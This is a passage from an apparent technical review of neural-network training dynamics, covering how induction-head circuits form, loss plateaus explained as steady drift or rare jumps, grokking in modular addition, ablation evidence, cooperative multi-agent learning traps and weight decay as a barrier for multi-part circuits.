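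In a simpler experiment early in the project, they froze the first layer of a fully trained network and trained a second layer on top of it. The second layer learned much faster when the first layer came from a network with the same random initialisation as the second layer. The likely reason is that this first layer had come to write in directions of the residual stream that the second layer's initial weights already happened to read. First layers from two other initialisations also came from networks that had learned the task, but they write in different directions. This experiment provides some of the most direct evidence that starting overlap matters in attention heads, although it covers only one second layer and three first layers.

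### Partners of intermediate strength, and spare heads

In one experiment, Singh and colleagues clamped the second-layer head's attention at different strengths. At a strength of 0.4, for example, the head put 70% of its attention on the correct label and 30% on the wrong one. With perfect attention, the copying part learned smoothly and quickly. At lower nonzero strengths, it learned smoothly but more slowly. At zero strength, the usual plateau and jump returned, because the network learned the task with the layer's other heads instead of the clamped one.

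A head that attended only to the wrong label also worked, because the network learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one. A partner with the wrong sign can therefore still give the copying part a useful learning signal, as with the random feedback weights in the section on chance correlations. Imperfect versions of this circuit worked less well with different pairs of labels. Singh and colleagues suspect that this is why the circuit doesn't emerge naturally when there are more than two labels.

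They also trained the network with only one second-layer head active, once for each of the eight heads. Every head learned the task on its own, but somewhat later than the full network did. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to emerge in the full network and ended up the strongest. The other heads didn't keep their order. The second to emerge in the full network was the third slowest when trained alone, so the heads influence one another. Spare heads moderately speed up learning, which agrees with the results on width in sparse parity.

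Each of the three previous-token heads in the first layer could by itself support at least one of the strong induction heads. An induction head therefore doesn't need one particular partner, which makes it more likely that a usable one is available.

More varied data delayed the jump, and Singh and colleagues used clamping to find which part was responsible. Adding characters made matching take longer to learn but not copying, while adding labels made copying take longer but not matching. They suggest that a larger vocabulary might therefore delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder.

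### What clamping leaves unmeasured

Clamping shows how fast a part learns when its partners are finished, but it doesn't measure the gradient on that part when they are missing. Comparing clamped training with normal training gives only indirect evidence about that gradient. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from a normal run, gave the head perfect attention at each one, and recorded the loss to measure how well the copying part worked at that point. This loss also stayed flat for a while and then changed suddenly, whereas the copying part improved immediately when they clamped attention from the start.

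The copying part learns late when its partners are missing and early when they are present. But the flat stretch would look the same whether the gradient was zero, weak or opposing. Telling these cases apart would require recording the gradient on each part during a normal run, averaging out the noise over many sequences, and checking whether the gradient points towards the part's final form.

The language models of Olsson and colleagues give similar evidence on a larger scale. In some of them, every attention head could mix the current token's key with the previous token's key in learned proportions. This mixing performs the function of the previous-token head within a single layer. One-layer models with this change learned to use earlier text in a way they otherwise could not, and deeper models learned to do so earlier than usual. Supplying the previous-token function therefore speeds up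 the formation of induction heads on real text too, but this experiment also doesn't measure the gradient without that function.

### Holding a partner in its untrained state

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) came closer to measuring the effect of a missing partner by freezing parts of the model at their random initial values. Its sequences imitate Shakespeare one character at a time, with each character setting the odds of the next. The exceptions are a few trigger characters, each of which is always followed by the same character within a sequence, though that character changes from one sequence to the next. The model can predict it only by looking back to the trigger's earlier appearance. With the same triggers in every sequence, a two-layer transformer predicted these characters with over 99% accuracy, compared with about 55% for a one-layer model.

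In their freezing experiments, Bietti and colleagues used a simplified transformer in which only three matrices had to learn the circuit. One controls previous-token attention, another controls matching, and the output matrix turns what the second-layer head retrieves into a prediction. They froze some of these matrices for the first 300 iterations. While the output matrix was frozen, neither attention matrix learned anything recognisable. When both attention matrices were frozen instead, the output matrix still learned which prediction each retrieved character should make more likely, although accuracy remained poor.

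The output matrix can learn first because uniform attention already gives it a signal. When a trigger repeats, the correct next character must have appeared earlier in the sequence, while any other character appears no more often than usual. An average over the whole sequence therefore contains slightly more of the correct character than chance would give, and the output matrix learns to copy it to the output.

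The attention matrices lack such a signal at first. A random output matrix turns the correct character into an arbitrary prediction, so attending to that character more helps about as often as it hurts. Bietti and colleagues scored a matrix by whether its strongest association was the right one. This score can't distinguish a gradient of zero from one too weak to matter in 300 iterations. After the output matrix had learned, both attention matrices could learn. The matching matrix learned more easily with the previous-token matrix frozen than the previous-token matrix did with the matching matrix frozen, and training both together worked best.

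In a simplified setting, Bietti and colleagues proved that three gradient steps can build the whole circuit, first on the output matrix, then on matching, and then on previous-token attention. The proof assumes unlimited data. It shows that each part has a usable gradient at its step, but not how long ordinary training takes when all three parts learn at once.

### Copying first, the previous-token head last

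Muşat and colleagues worked out how long an induction head takes to form when all its parts train together. In their task, the model reads N pairs of an item and a label, followed by one of the items again, and must give that item's label. All weights start at zero, and training uses the exact average gradient. They proved that the weights vary along only 19 directions, however large the model. In experiments, three of these directions made up the finished induction head, and the head formed slightly sooner when they trained only those three than when they trained all the weights.

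Call the three strengths p for previous-token attention, m for matching and c for copying. While p and m are still small, their equations reduce to approximately

push on c = (1 − c)/N

push on m = c/(2N²)

push on p = mc/(2N²)

When copying, matching and previous-token attention all start at zero, only copying has a nonzero gradient, because uniform attention returns an average that includes the right label. Matching receives a weak gradient as copying develops, and previous-token attention receives one as matching develops. Copying is like the low first step of the staircase targets discussed earlier. The induction circuit is therefore much easier to learn than a bare product of three inputs, although both have three parts.

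In the full equations for 20 pairs, copying reaches a strength of ½ after roughly 14 units of time (each again 1/η steps), matching after roughly 390 and previous-token attention after roughly 690. The loss falls from 1 to about 0.975 as copying develops, is still about 0.96 after 930 units, and collapses at around 1,000. Muşat and colleagues count a part as having emerged when it reaches a strength of ½, but this is a low threshold. With 20 pairs, a strength of ½ raises the last label's attention to the item before it only from 2.6% to 4.2%.

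If the previous-token head were perfect from the start, the gradient on matching would be 39 times larger, and the whole circuit would form in about 40 units of time. The missing partner therefore makes training about 25 times longer here. Training time grows in proportion to N with a ready-made partner and to N² without one, so the slowdown increases with context length. The missing partner only slows training, but the slowdown could be large in long contexts. The N² result assumes that the answer is always in the last pair, where the trace of the previous token is faintest. Answers nearer the start would give matching a stronger signal.

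The equations also suggest that a wrong sign does little harm. Suppose copying has already developed and m starts at −0.02. The gradient then pushes p down, because a head that avoids matches would benefit from a worse previous-token signal. But it still pushes m up, because attention weights can't be negative, so the trace of A always has the right sign. By the time m crosses zero, p has fallen by only about 0.0002. Real transformers are harder to predict, since each of the three strengths is spread over many weights and sampling noise could overwhelm the early pushes. Muşat and colleagues' proof includes neither complication.

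The three strengths in Muşat and colleagues' model match those in an earlier model of a similar task, from Reddy's *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (2024). Reddy describes the attention scores directly with three parameters, while Muşat and colleagues derive theirs from the weights of a simplified transformer. In both models, previous-token attention affects the answer only through matching, so the gradient for previous-token attention is zero while matching is zero.

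*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves that a two-layer transformer can learn a related task, in which the model has to infer from the context how likely each token is to follow another. According to Muşat and colleagues, the proof uses staged training. So each part must receive a usable gradient at its own stage, while the parts that come later are still untrained. Because the procedure fixes the order in advance, it can't show which part ordinary training would build first.

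In the experiments of Bietti and colleagues and the theory of Muşat and colleagues, the previous-token head forms last. The eye story implies the reverse order. That order may still hold for natural text, where a previous-token head can be useful by itself.

### What sets the timing in language models

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) reports that, on natural text, a simple equation combining batch size and context size predicts when induction heads form, and that model size does not affect the timing. If formation depended mainly on a lucky pair of heads, larger models should form the circuit earlier because they have more pairs. However, their wider residual streams could partly cancel this advantage.

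Aoyama and colleagues found that whether induction heads form depends strongly on how often pairs of adjacent tokens repeat within a text and how reliably the second token follows when the first one reappears. A boundary in terms of these two values separates the data that produce induction heads from the data that don't. Frequent and reliable repetition is enough by itself, but near the boundary other properties of the data also matter, such as how common the different tokens are.

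The boundary may not be a true barrier. If only one sequence in a thousand contains a useful repetition, the average push on every part of the circuit is a thousand times smaller, while the noise from the rest of the text stays about the same. By the earlier rule, the number of examples needed grows as 1/p², where p is the size of the push, so training would need about a million times as many examples before the push stood out. Runs of limited length can't show whether a circuit will never form or just needs far more data. But if reliability is so low that the token after A doesn't help predict what will follow A next time, the circuit has no benefit, and the gradient should not favor it even with all its parts in place.

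## What happens during the plateau: steady drift or a rare jump

When a network learns sparse parity or forms an induction circuit, the loss stays nearly flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. Either steady drift or a rare jump could explain this curve. With drift, the components improve steadily along a weak average gradient, but the loss barely changes because it depends on their product. With a jump, sampling noise perturbs the weights without cumulative progress until it happens to align all the components at once. Measurements inside the network could track progress toward the drop if it came from drift, but they could not predict a jump.

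### What each account predicts

Suppose a circuit has three parts, and noise lines up each of them independently in one attempt out of 20. All three then line up in one attempt out of 8,000, so the average wait is 8,000 attempts. The attempts are independent, so the wait is memoryless, meaning that a run that has already waited 10,000 attempts still has 8,000 to go on average. The wait follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. One run in ten would finish within about 840 attempts, and one in ten would need more than 18,400.

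Waiting times vary much less under steady drift than under rare jumps. In the two-weight model, making the starting weights 10,000 times smaller only tripled the wait.

| | Steady drift | Rare jump |
|---|---|---|
| Waits across random starts | Cluster around a typical value | Spread as wide as their mean |
| Same start, different batches | Similar waits | Waits as scattered as with different starts |
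| More sampling noise | Same wait or longer | Usually a shorter wait |
| More candidate units | Slightly shorter wait | Wait shrinks in proportion |
| Inside the network | Parts improve during the plateau | Nothing builds up |

The two can also combine at a saddle, where noise may supply the first small displacement and drift may then enlarge it. The wait then depends on the noise, but only logarithmically if two parts are missing, so it still looks much more like drift than a rare jump. The parity networks of Barak and colleagues matched the drift column on waiting times, batches, width and movement in the weights.

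### Modular addition and grokking

In addition modulo 113, numbers wrap around after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but failed on the others until around 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed and rather sudden generalisation grokking.

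The finished network turns each number into an angle. At frequency 14, for example, the number a becomes 14a/113 of a full turn. Adding two angles corresponds to adding two numbers modulo 113, because a full turn leaves an angle unchanged. The network scores each candidate answer c by the cosine of the angle for a + b − c, which is 1 for the right answer. A single frequency separates the answers poorly, since at frequency 14 an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies, and only the right answer scores 1 on all of them.

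The parts of this circuit need each other, since some weights produce the angles, others combine them, and others read off the result. Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the circuit to define two measures. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies, so it measures how well the new circuit would do alone. Excluded loss removes only those five, so it measures how much the network relies on them. Both changed continuously long before performance on unseen pairs improved.

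Nanda and colleagues divided training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, in which weight decay removes the memorised solution. Test accuracy jumped during cleanup, when the general mechanism was already in place. This is evidence for drift and against Millidge's 2022 suggestion that SGD finds the general rule by wandering at random among weight settings that all fit the training data. Every step used all the training pairs, so there was no sampling noise to drive such wandering. The networks trained from all five random starts generalised.

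The result has limited bearing on missing partners, because the flat curve is the test loss. The training loss was already close to zero, and the networks did not generalise without regularisation such as weight decay. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, reviews one account in which the general circuit does the same job with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it over memorisation. Modular addition therefore shows a circuit with several parts growing gradually, helped by a penalty on large weights.

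Researchers usually define such measures from the finished circuit and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out. This can make random movement look like steady progress. Suppose a walk moves one step up or down on each coin toss. Walks that end at +100 after 10,000 tosses were on average at +50 halfway through, although no toss favoured either direction. Tracing the five frequencies in the final circuit backwards has the same effect if their growth is random. This problem does not arise for modular addition with full-batch training, but it remains for networks trained on small batches.

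### How the starting phases choose the winners

A noise-free version of the task also shows what determines which frequencies remain after training. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained two-layer networks with 512 units on addition modulo 23, which has 11 possible frequencies. In the trained network, each unit responds to only one of them. At initialisation, every unit is a mixture of all 11, because any list of random weights can be written as a sum of waves.

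Each frequency in a unit has a size and a phase in the incoming weights, and another size and phase in the outgoing weights. The phase is the point on the circle where the wave peaks. In a finished unit, the outgoing phase is exactly twice the incoming phase. The misalignment D is how far a frequency is from this relation. He and colleagues showed that, with small starting weights, the cosine of D governs how fast the frequency grows, and the sine of D governs how fast its phase turns.

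Suppose one frequency in a unit starts with D = 20° and another with D = 120°. The cosines are 0.94 and −0.5, so the first grows at once while the second shrinks. But the phase of the second keeps turning towards alignment, and once D falls below 90° that frequency grows too, though the first is far ahead by then. As with the wrong-signed partner in the two-weight model, the gradient on the second frequency is opposing at first and later reverses.

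In the simulations of He and colleagues, all the frequencies in a unit grew in parallel, D fell steadily to zero without overshooting, and the winning frequency usually began with a large size and a small misalignment. Randomness enters only when the weights are initialized, and the rest of training follows from those weights. This is a pure case of steady drift, although the analysis assumes small initial weights, a squared activation and exact gradients.

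They also tracked grokking, with three quarters of the pairs in the training set. The frequencies were already growing at different rates while the network memorised. Weight decay then pruned the weaker frequencies in each unit, and the test loss fell sharply. Here, too, much of the movement towards the general solution came before the test loss began to fall.

### Movement under other flat curves

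The plateau in modular addition is unusual, but similar measurements exist for plateaus in the training loss itself. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a small transformer with one attention head to read 16 numbers and output the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The first output was a copy of the first number. Each training step used a fresh batch of 256 sequences, so the network could not memorise the data.

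The network learned the copying quickly. The loss then stayed nearly flat, most clearly between steps 50 and 150, while the average share of attention on the tokens that the finished network uses rose gradually. The flat loss is evidence that this smooth average doesn't hide separate jumps in separate rows of attention. Each answer needs its own row, so each jump would have solved one more answer, and the loss would have fallen in stages.

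Gopalani and Hu then shortened the plateau by multiplying the attention on the correct tokens by 10 from the start. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 made the plateau much longer. When they gave the model a finished attention pattern, the later layers learned without a significant plateau. The plateau remained when they instead supplied a finished version of the later feed-forward layer, or of the layers that read in and write out tokens.

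The contrast suggests that slow attention learning sets the length of the plateau, and that a better component after the head does little to speed it up. These runs favour drift, because partial progress on attention led to a faster finish. Partial progress would not help if the plateau ended in a rare jump.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, reduced a similar plateau to two numbers. Their model receives T random vectors of dimension d, and the right answer is a fixed linear function of the last one. It has to learn the function and to attend to the last vector. Let w measure how far it has learned the function, and let g be the lead of the last vector's attention score over the others. Both start at zero, and while they are small

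push on w = (1 + g) / (T√d)

push on g = w / (T√d)

Attention has zero gradient at first because nothing yet uses what it fetches. The function has a weak gradient because uniform attention includes a 1/T share of the correct vector. As w grows, g also gets a gradient, and each then strengthens the other. Nanda suggested a loop like this for induction heads, and here it appears explicitly in the equations.

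In the full equations with T = 512 and d = 64, this progress barely affects the loss at first. After about 4,100 units of time, attention to the right vector has doubled from 1/512 to about 1/250, and w has covered about a seventh of its distance. The model's answer depends on the product of the two, which is still below 0.1% of its final value. The loss collapses at around 5,500 units, over a period of only a few hundred units.

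In simulations by Zucchet and colleagues, the length of the plateau was almost exactly proportional to T√d. They also trained ordinary two-layer transformers with Adam, and the plateau again followed a power law, though with different exponents. If the plateau ended with a rare, memoryless jump, its length would vary so much between runs that a smooth law would appear only after averaging over many of them. Showing the relevant vector several times in each sequence shortened the plateau, and in the simple model it did so in proportion to the number of repeats. This also fits drift, since repetition strengthens the average signal from the start.

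### A plateau with its curvature measured

The evidence is less clear in *Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026), which measured the shape of the loss around a network stuck on a plateau. In the paper's task, a string of six characters has K possible answers, and a two-character selector determines which one is right. A network that ignores the selector can do no better than guess among the K answers, which gives a loss of ln K, or 3.0 for 20 answers. Small four-layer transformers reached that loss within a few hundred steps and stayed there for hundreds or thousands more before their loss fell to almost zero.

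For K = 20, the strongest upward curvature on the plateau was about 2.8 and the strongest downward curvature about −0.005, so the network was at or near a saddle. With plain gradient descent at the same learning rate of 0.001, a displacement along the direction of strongest downward curvature would need about 200,000 steps to grow by a factor of 2.7. The networks escaped within thousands of steps. They trained with a variant of Adam, which enlarges the steps taken along small gradients, and this probably accounts for much of the difference.

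The noise results are evidence against a jump over a barrier. Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 made the steps larger and noisier, and lengthened the wait from 2,100 to 7,550 steps, a factor of 3.6. Drift without noise would have been faster at the higher learning rate. Similarly, in the phase-retrieval result, too high a learning rate let noise stop a small overlap from growing.

Batch size had a weaker effect. The network needed about 410,000 examples with batches of 128 or 256, 461,000 with batches of 64 and 742,000 with batches of 32. Smaller batches are noisier, so this fits the claim that noise lengthens the wait. But the largest and least noisy batch, 512, also needed more examples (512,000), and the longest wait was only 1.8 times the shortest. Neither experiment isolates sampling noise. Sahasrabudhe acknowledges this and suggests that future work add random noise to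 the gradient while keeping everything else the same.

On average, the network began to depend on the selectors about halfway through the wait. Sahasrabudhe tested for this by shuffling the selectors among the examples of a batch, which raises the loss only if the network is using them. Removing one first-layer head during the transition raised the loss by 1.72, more than removing any other, so this head seems to play the largest role in routing the selector. Before the transition, removing it raised the loss by only about 0.02. Under the drift account, the early effect should be this small because the loss depends on the product of several weak parts.

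Successive changes in the weights during the plateau pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with an average cosine of about 0.04, which rose to about 0.8 at the transition. Sahasrabudhe interprets the early movement as a random walk that ends when the network happens to line up with the exit. But steady drift could also produce a cosine of 0.04, if each change had a steady part a fifth of its length and the rest were independent noise, since 0.2 squared is 0.04. After 25 such changes, the steady parts would add up to about as much as the noise. The cosine doesn't show whether the steady part has anything to do with the circuit.

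Most of these figures come from a single random start. For settings that Sahasrabudhe ran from three starts, the standard deviation of the wait was between 22% and 71% of its mean, compared with 100% for a memoryless wait. This range includes only settings in which all three runs finished within 50,000 steps, so it leaves out the longest waits and understates the spread.

The learning-rate effect reappeared with three starts for K = 20, where the average wait rose from 5,750 steps at 0.002 to 30,300 at 0.003. For K = 5, there was no clear trend between learning rates of 0.005 and 0.01. Together, these experiments suggest that a slow build-up causes the escape, rather than noise, but much of the spread in the waits remains unexplained.

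### The case for rare jumps

The most developed argument for the jump account is Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, an unreviewed preprint by an independent researcher. Dong treats the formation of a circuit like the first crystal in a cooling liquid, which appears only when enough molecules happen to line up together. The proposed law is

rate = sites × attempts × drive × e^(−βK) − destruction

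Sites are the places in the network where the circuit could form, drive is how strongly the data favor it, and K is the number of parts that still have to line up. Each of these parts multiplies the average wait by e^β.

Some of the toy experiments show jump-like waits. With 60 random starts per setting, easy tasks took nearly the same time in every run, with a spread of 7%. In the hardest settings, the waits were close to memoryless after an initial delay, and doubling the number of attention heads cut the wait by a factor of about 2.4. Both findings match the jump column of the table and differ from what Barak and colleagues found for parity. The wait may depend mainly on drift while the average gradient stands out from the noise, and mainly on chance once it doesn't.

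However, the networks in the hardest settings learned a shortcut instead of the circuit that Dong had designed. They were supposed to add the last three tokens modulo 64. Whenever the previous token was itself such a sum, subtracting one equation from the other gave the answer as twice the previous token minus the token four places back, so the networks needed only two tokens. Dong discovered this by testing cases in which the shortcut fails, and withdrew the estimate of β based on these runs. The waits still look memoryless, but nobody has counted the parts of the circuit that the networks learned.

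Dong's test of missing parts used a parity task that has no such shortcut. Networks first learned a parity of some of the relevant bits, and Dong then measured how long they took to learn the full parity. With three parts missing, the median time was 4,550 steps for a three-part circuit, 6,225 for a four-part circuit, and 5,412 for a five-part circuit. Each median comes from 8 to 16 runs, and the error ranges are wide. The wait seems to depend on how many parts are missing and hardly at all on the size of the circuit.

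Drift predicts the same thing. In the K-part model, when two of five parts are finished, they multiply the push on the other three by 1, which leaves exactly the equations of a three-part circuit. The leap conjecture also counts only the new inputs. So the test shows that finished parts no longer add to the learning time, but it can't distinguish a joint jump from weak parts that grow together.

Dong also proves that a predictor that sees only some of the relevant bits in this parity task can do no better than chance, and concludes that the average gradient cannot build part of the solution. But the proof does not rule out a gradient on individual weights. The units of a network read all the bits at once, so each relevant weight usually has its own weak gradient, as in the parity calculation of Barak and colleagues.

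Treating the wait as a series of fresh attempts also requires an assumption that Dong calls mixing and describes as unproved. Under this assumption, the weights wander enough during the plateau that their position stops depending on where they were before. Dong's memoryless waits are consistent with mixing but don't prove it. Two other sets of experiments show little sign of it. In the parity experiments of Barak and colleagues, the starting weights still determined the time to success. In the induction experiments of Singh and colleagues, the second-layer head that learned fastest on its own was also the first to form in the full network.

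Dong estimates β at about 0.23 for Pythia, a family of real language models with public training checkpoints. Each additional part therefore multiplies the wait by only 1.26, compared with at least 11 in the parity task. Dong concludes that real circuits do not form by blind search, and that parts with some use of their own form first, with little delay. In the same models, the previous-token head appears before the induction head. The eye story implies this order for natural text, but the order is reversed in the controlled tasks.

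The timing of the two heads is also regular. In five Pythia models, the induction head's arrival time was about 1.24 times the previous-token head's. Dong fixed this ratio and used it to predict when the induction head would form in six other models. The median error was 5%, and every prediction was within 25%. If the two arrival times were independent memoryless waits, a prediction would fall within 25% only about one time in eight, so six out of six would be extremely unlikely. A fixed sequence of steps with a common pace explains the result more easily, although a short random wait after the first head would be hard to rule out.

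### Can removing a part show how a circuit was built?

Dong's main evidence from real models comes from switching off one attention head (ablation) and measuring how much of a capability remains. The tests covered seven capabilities, such as copying and subject–verb agreement, in Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. In 32 of 120 combinations of model, checkpoint and capability, the capability was measurable and depended on at least two heads. Removing one of those heads left a median of 17% of the capability, while removing a random other head left all of it. If each of those heads had contributed an equal share, between 50% and 83% would have remained, depending on the number of heads. All 32 cases fell below that prediction.

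Dong takes this as a sign that the circuits formed without partial credit, but the two-weight model shows why that doesn't follow. When training is finished, a = b = 1 and the circuit's output is ab = 1. Setting either weight to zero makes the output zero, so an ablation would find that the circuit depends entirely on both parts. Yet gradient descent builds the circuit by steady drift from a = b = 0.01, and each small increase in either weight lowers the loss. At a = b = 0.5, the circuit already produces a quarter of its final output.

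Ablation compares the complete circuit with one that is missing a part but has everything else at full strength. Training doesn't have to pass through that state, because the parts can all start weak and improve together. A low score after ablation therefore shows that the finished parts need each other, but not what gradient each part received while the others were weak. A circuit built by jumps would give the same result as one built by drift.

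The selection of cases weakens the test further. Dong identifies the parts of a circuit as the heads whose removal destroys the capability, and the test counts only cases with at least two such heads. Removing one therefore causes a large loss partly because the heads were chosen for that effect.

The ablation result also changes with the checkpoint. By the end of training, the 410-million-parameter and one-billion-parameter models have several interchangeable copies of the copying circuit, and removing any single head leaves accuracy unchanged at 95%. Ablation at that checkpoint would suggest that the circuit has no necessary parts, although the way it formed has not changed. Dong therefore ablates only shortly after a circuit appears, which gives a better count of the parts but still describes a finished circuit.

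### A capability withheld too long

The preprint also reports that a network can lose the ability to form a circuit. Dong continued training the 70-million-parameter Pythia model on plain text, then switched, at different points, to a mix that included many passages of repeated random tokens, which reward induction. When Dong switched immediately, the induction circuit took about 500 steps to form. After 600 or 1,200 steps of plain text, it took about 1,100. After 3,600 steps, it did not form within 4,400 further steps. The loss on held-out text fell smoothly throughout, so an ordinary loss curve did not show the change.

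Larger models kept the ability longer. The deadline was around 3,200 steps at 70 million parameters, more than 6,000 at 160 million, and more than 8,000 at 410 million. Dong also found that the attention heads became more sharply focused during the wait, and that this closely tracked the growing delay.

The circuit could still form when the share of repeated passages was higher. Success rose abruptly with that share. No run succeeded with up to 69% repeated passages, two out of three did at 71%, and both runs did at each share from 72% up. Resetting the query and key weights, which determine where heads attend, to fresh random values also worked in all six runs. Resetting the weights that determine what heads copy worked in none. The deadline is therefore a practical limit for one mix of data and one length of training. There were few runs, and 4,400 steps is only about nine times as long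 as a fresh network takes to form the circuit, so these results are far from establishing that it would never form.

Drift under a weak gradient could plausibly explain the delay. In Zucchet and colleagues' model, the gradient on a token's attention score is roughly proportional to the attention the token already receives. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over 500 tokens, so each receives 0.2%. If the head later puts 99% of its attention on one token and spreads the rest evenly, each of the others receives about 0.002%, and the gradient on their scores is about 100 times weaker. A head that has already specialized in another task can therefore still have a gradient towards the new one, but a very weak one.

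A head's current function may also hold it in place. In an idealised model, Dong proves that the data a head already serves pull it back whenever it strays, while the new circuit's pull on it is proportional to the product of the attention each needed token receives. That product is tiny until the circuit is nearly complete. The proof that training then fails to reach the circuit relies on the average forces on each head, so it doesn't use the mixing assumption. In that model, the gradient opposes the change, and sampling noise would have to push several heads against it at once.

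## Cases where the gradient pushes back

A weak gradient delays a circuit, but an opposing gradient can keep it from ever forming, as the two-weight model showed with an assumed cost on each weight. Opposition can also come from an untrained partner that increases the loss, from weight decay, or from a simpler solution that already solves most of the task. Some tasks that transformers fail to learn may involve opposition too, though it is hard to distinguish from a very weak gradient.

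### A partner that punishes the right move

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) studies pairs of reinforcement learners, programs that try actions and learn to prefer those with higher payoffs. In its climbing game, each agent picks one of its own three actions, and both receive the same payoff.

| | b0 | b1 | b2 | A's average if B picks at random |
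|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| a1 | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| a2 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |
| B's average if A picks at random | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 | |

The best pair of actions is a0 and b0, worth 11. But an agent that plays its half of this pair against a random partner loses 6.3 on average, so both agents learn to avoid their halves. Claus and Boutilier's agents used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff. They first settled on a2 and b2, worth 5. B then switched to b1, which raised the payoff to 6, and A switched to a1, which raised it to 7. They stayed there because any change by one agent alone lowers the payoff.

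Gradient ascent on the payoff runs into the same problem. Suppose each agent has a score for each action and turns its scores into probabilities with softmax, the function that attention heads use to produce attention weights. Then

push on a0's score = (probability of a0) × (a0's average payoff against B − the overall average payoff)

When both agents pick at random, the overall average is −3.4. The gradient on a0's score is therefore ⅓ × (−6.3 + 3.4), or about −0.96, and the gradient on b0's score is the same. The gradient on a2's score is about +2.4. After 100 steps with η = 0.01, the probability of a0 has fallen from 33% to about 6%, and that of b0 to about 11%. The policies then move slowly towards a1 and b1, as the Q-learning agents did.

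The two policies behave like two blocks of weights in one network. The weights are the six scores, three for each agent, and the loss is the negative of the shared payoff. When both agents do gradient ascent on the payoff at once, they take exactly the step that gradient descent would take on all six weights. Each block's gradient depends on the other block's current values, just as the gradient on one attention head depends on what the other heads currently do. For example, A could be a head that writes a label in one of three formats, and B a later head that reads one of three. A mismatch would then cause confident errors, which are worse than no label. The comparison works best for components that have to choose among options, as softmax attention does, because an ordinary weight can also escape by changing sign.

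This is a true barrier because no start in a region around the random policies reaches the payoff of 11. If B splits its remaining choices evenly, a0 becomes A's best action only once B picks b0 more than about 65% of the time. Spare pairs of agents don't help much. In the two-weight model with a cost, about four of 10,000 pairs started beyond the threshold by luck. Here, if the scores start with a standard deviation of 0.02, practically every pair starts with all its probabilities within a few percentage points of one third and therefore fails.

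*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this failure as relative overgeneralisation, in which agents converge on a worse outcome because its actions earn more on average with arbitrary partners. The size of the penalty for miscoordination determines whether this happens. In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, two matching pairs of actions give a reward of 10, a safe pair gives 2, combining actions from the two good pairs gives a penalty k (zero or negative), and all other combinations give 0. With a random partner, a good action earns (10 + k)/3 on average and the safe one earns 2/3. The gradient towards the good actions is therefore positive if k is above −8 and negative if it is below. In their experiments, the agents reached a good pair less often as the penalty grew.

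More information about the partner doesn't remove the barrier. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers agents that train with a shared critic, a network that estimates the payoff of both actions together. In expectation, each agent's policy gradient is the same as without the shared critic, because it still averages over the other agent's actions. Changing how the agents learn does help. Claus and Boutilier tried optimistic exploration, where an agent rates an action partly by what it would earn if the partner cooperated. A weighted version reached a good pair of actions in the penalty game every time. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), the ordinary update ended in a local optimum of the climbing game, while an optimistic one reached the best pair.

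### Weight decay and circuits with three or more parts

At ordinary strengths, weight decay doesn't trap two small parts, unlike the cost in the two-weight model. If λ is the strength of the decay, the loss is

L = ½(1 − ab)² + ½λ(a² + b²)

If a and b equal a small number x, the push on each is about x − λx. Both weights grow for any λ below 1, so a = b = 0 remains a saddle. If λ is 1 or more, a = b = 0 is the best solution.

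With three parts the loss is ½(1 − abc)² + ½λ(a² + b² + c²). When all three equal a small value x, the upward push on each is about x² − λx. The x² term shrinks faster than the penalty term λx as x gets smaller, so zero is a local minimum for any positive λ. With λ = 0.01, three equal parts grow if they start above 0.01 and shrink if they start below it. Starting from 0.02, they reach one half after about 6,700 steps at η = 0.01, compared with about 4,800 steps without decay. Starting from 0.005, they shrink towards zero. The loss is 0.5 at zero and about 0.015 in the finished circuit, including the penalty.

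The barrier remains when the three weights are unequal. If all three are smaller than about 0.01 in size, whatever their signs, the product of any two is smaller than 0.01 times the largest, so the largest always shrinks and all three end at zero.

For K equal parts, the threshold is about λ^(1/(K−2)).

| Number of parts | Threshold for λ = 0.01 | Threshold for λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | none |
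| 3 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.046 |

Weight decay can turn a long slowdown into a true barrier because it limits how long a circuit can take to form. A circuit with K equal parts forms only if the time it would need without decay is shorter than 1/((K−2)λ), where λ is the decay strength. For three parts and λ = 0.01, the limit is 100 time units. A circuit whose weights start at 0.005 would need 200, so it does not form. The same limit applies when each part is the component of a weight vector along a useful direction, because decay shrinks every component by the same factor. With 10,000 dimensions, that component typically starts at 0.01, so a decay of 0.0001, a common setting for image networks, leaves a four-part circuit right at the threshold.

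Ziyin and colleagues' theorem about deep linear networks depends on the same comparison. A network with one hidden layer multiplies two sets of weights, and one with two hidden layers multiplies three. Ziyin and colleagues also estimated the size of the trap around zero. For two hidden layers of width d, its radius is roughly λ/(d × signal), where the signal is how strongly inputs and targets correlate. Standard initial weights are about 1/√d in size. With d = 32 and λ = 0.01, the trap therefore reaches them only if the signal is below about 0.002. Ordinary tasks have much stronger signals, so standard initialisation starts well outside the trap.

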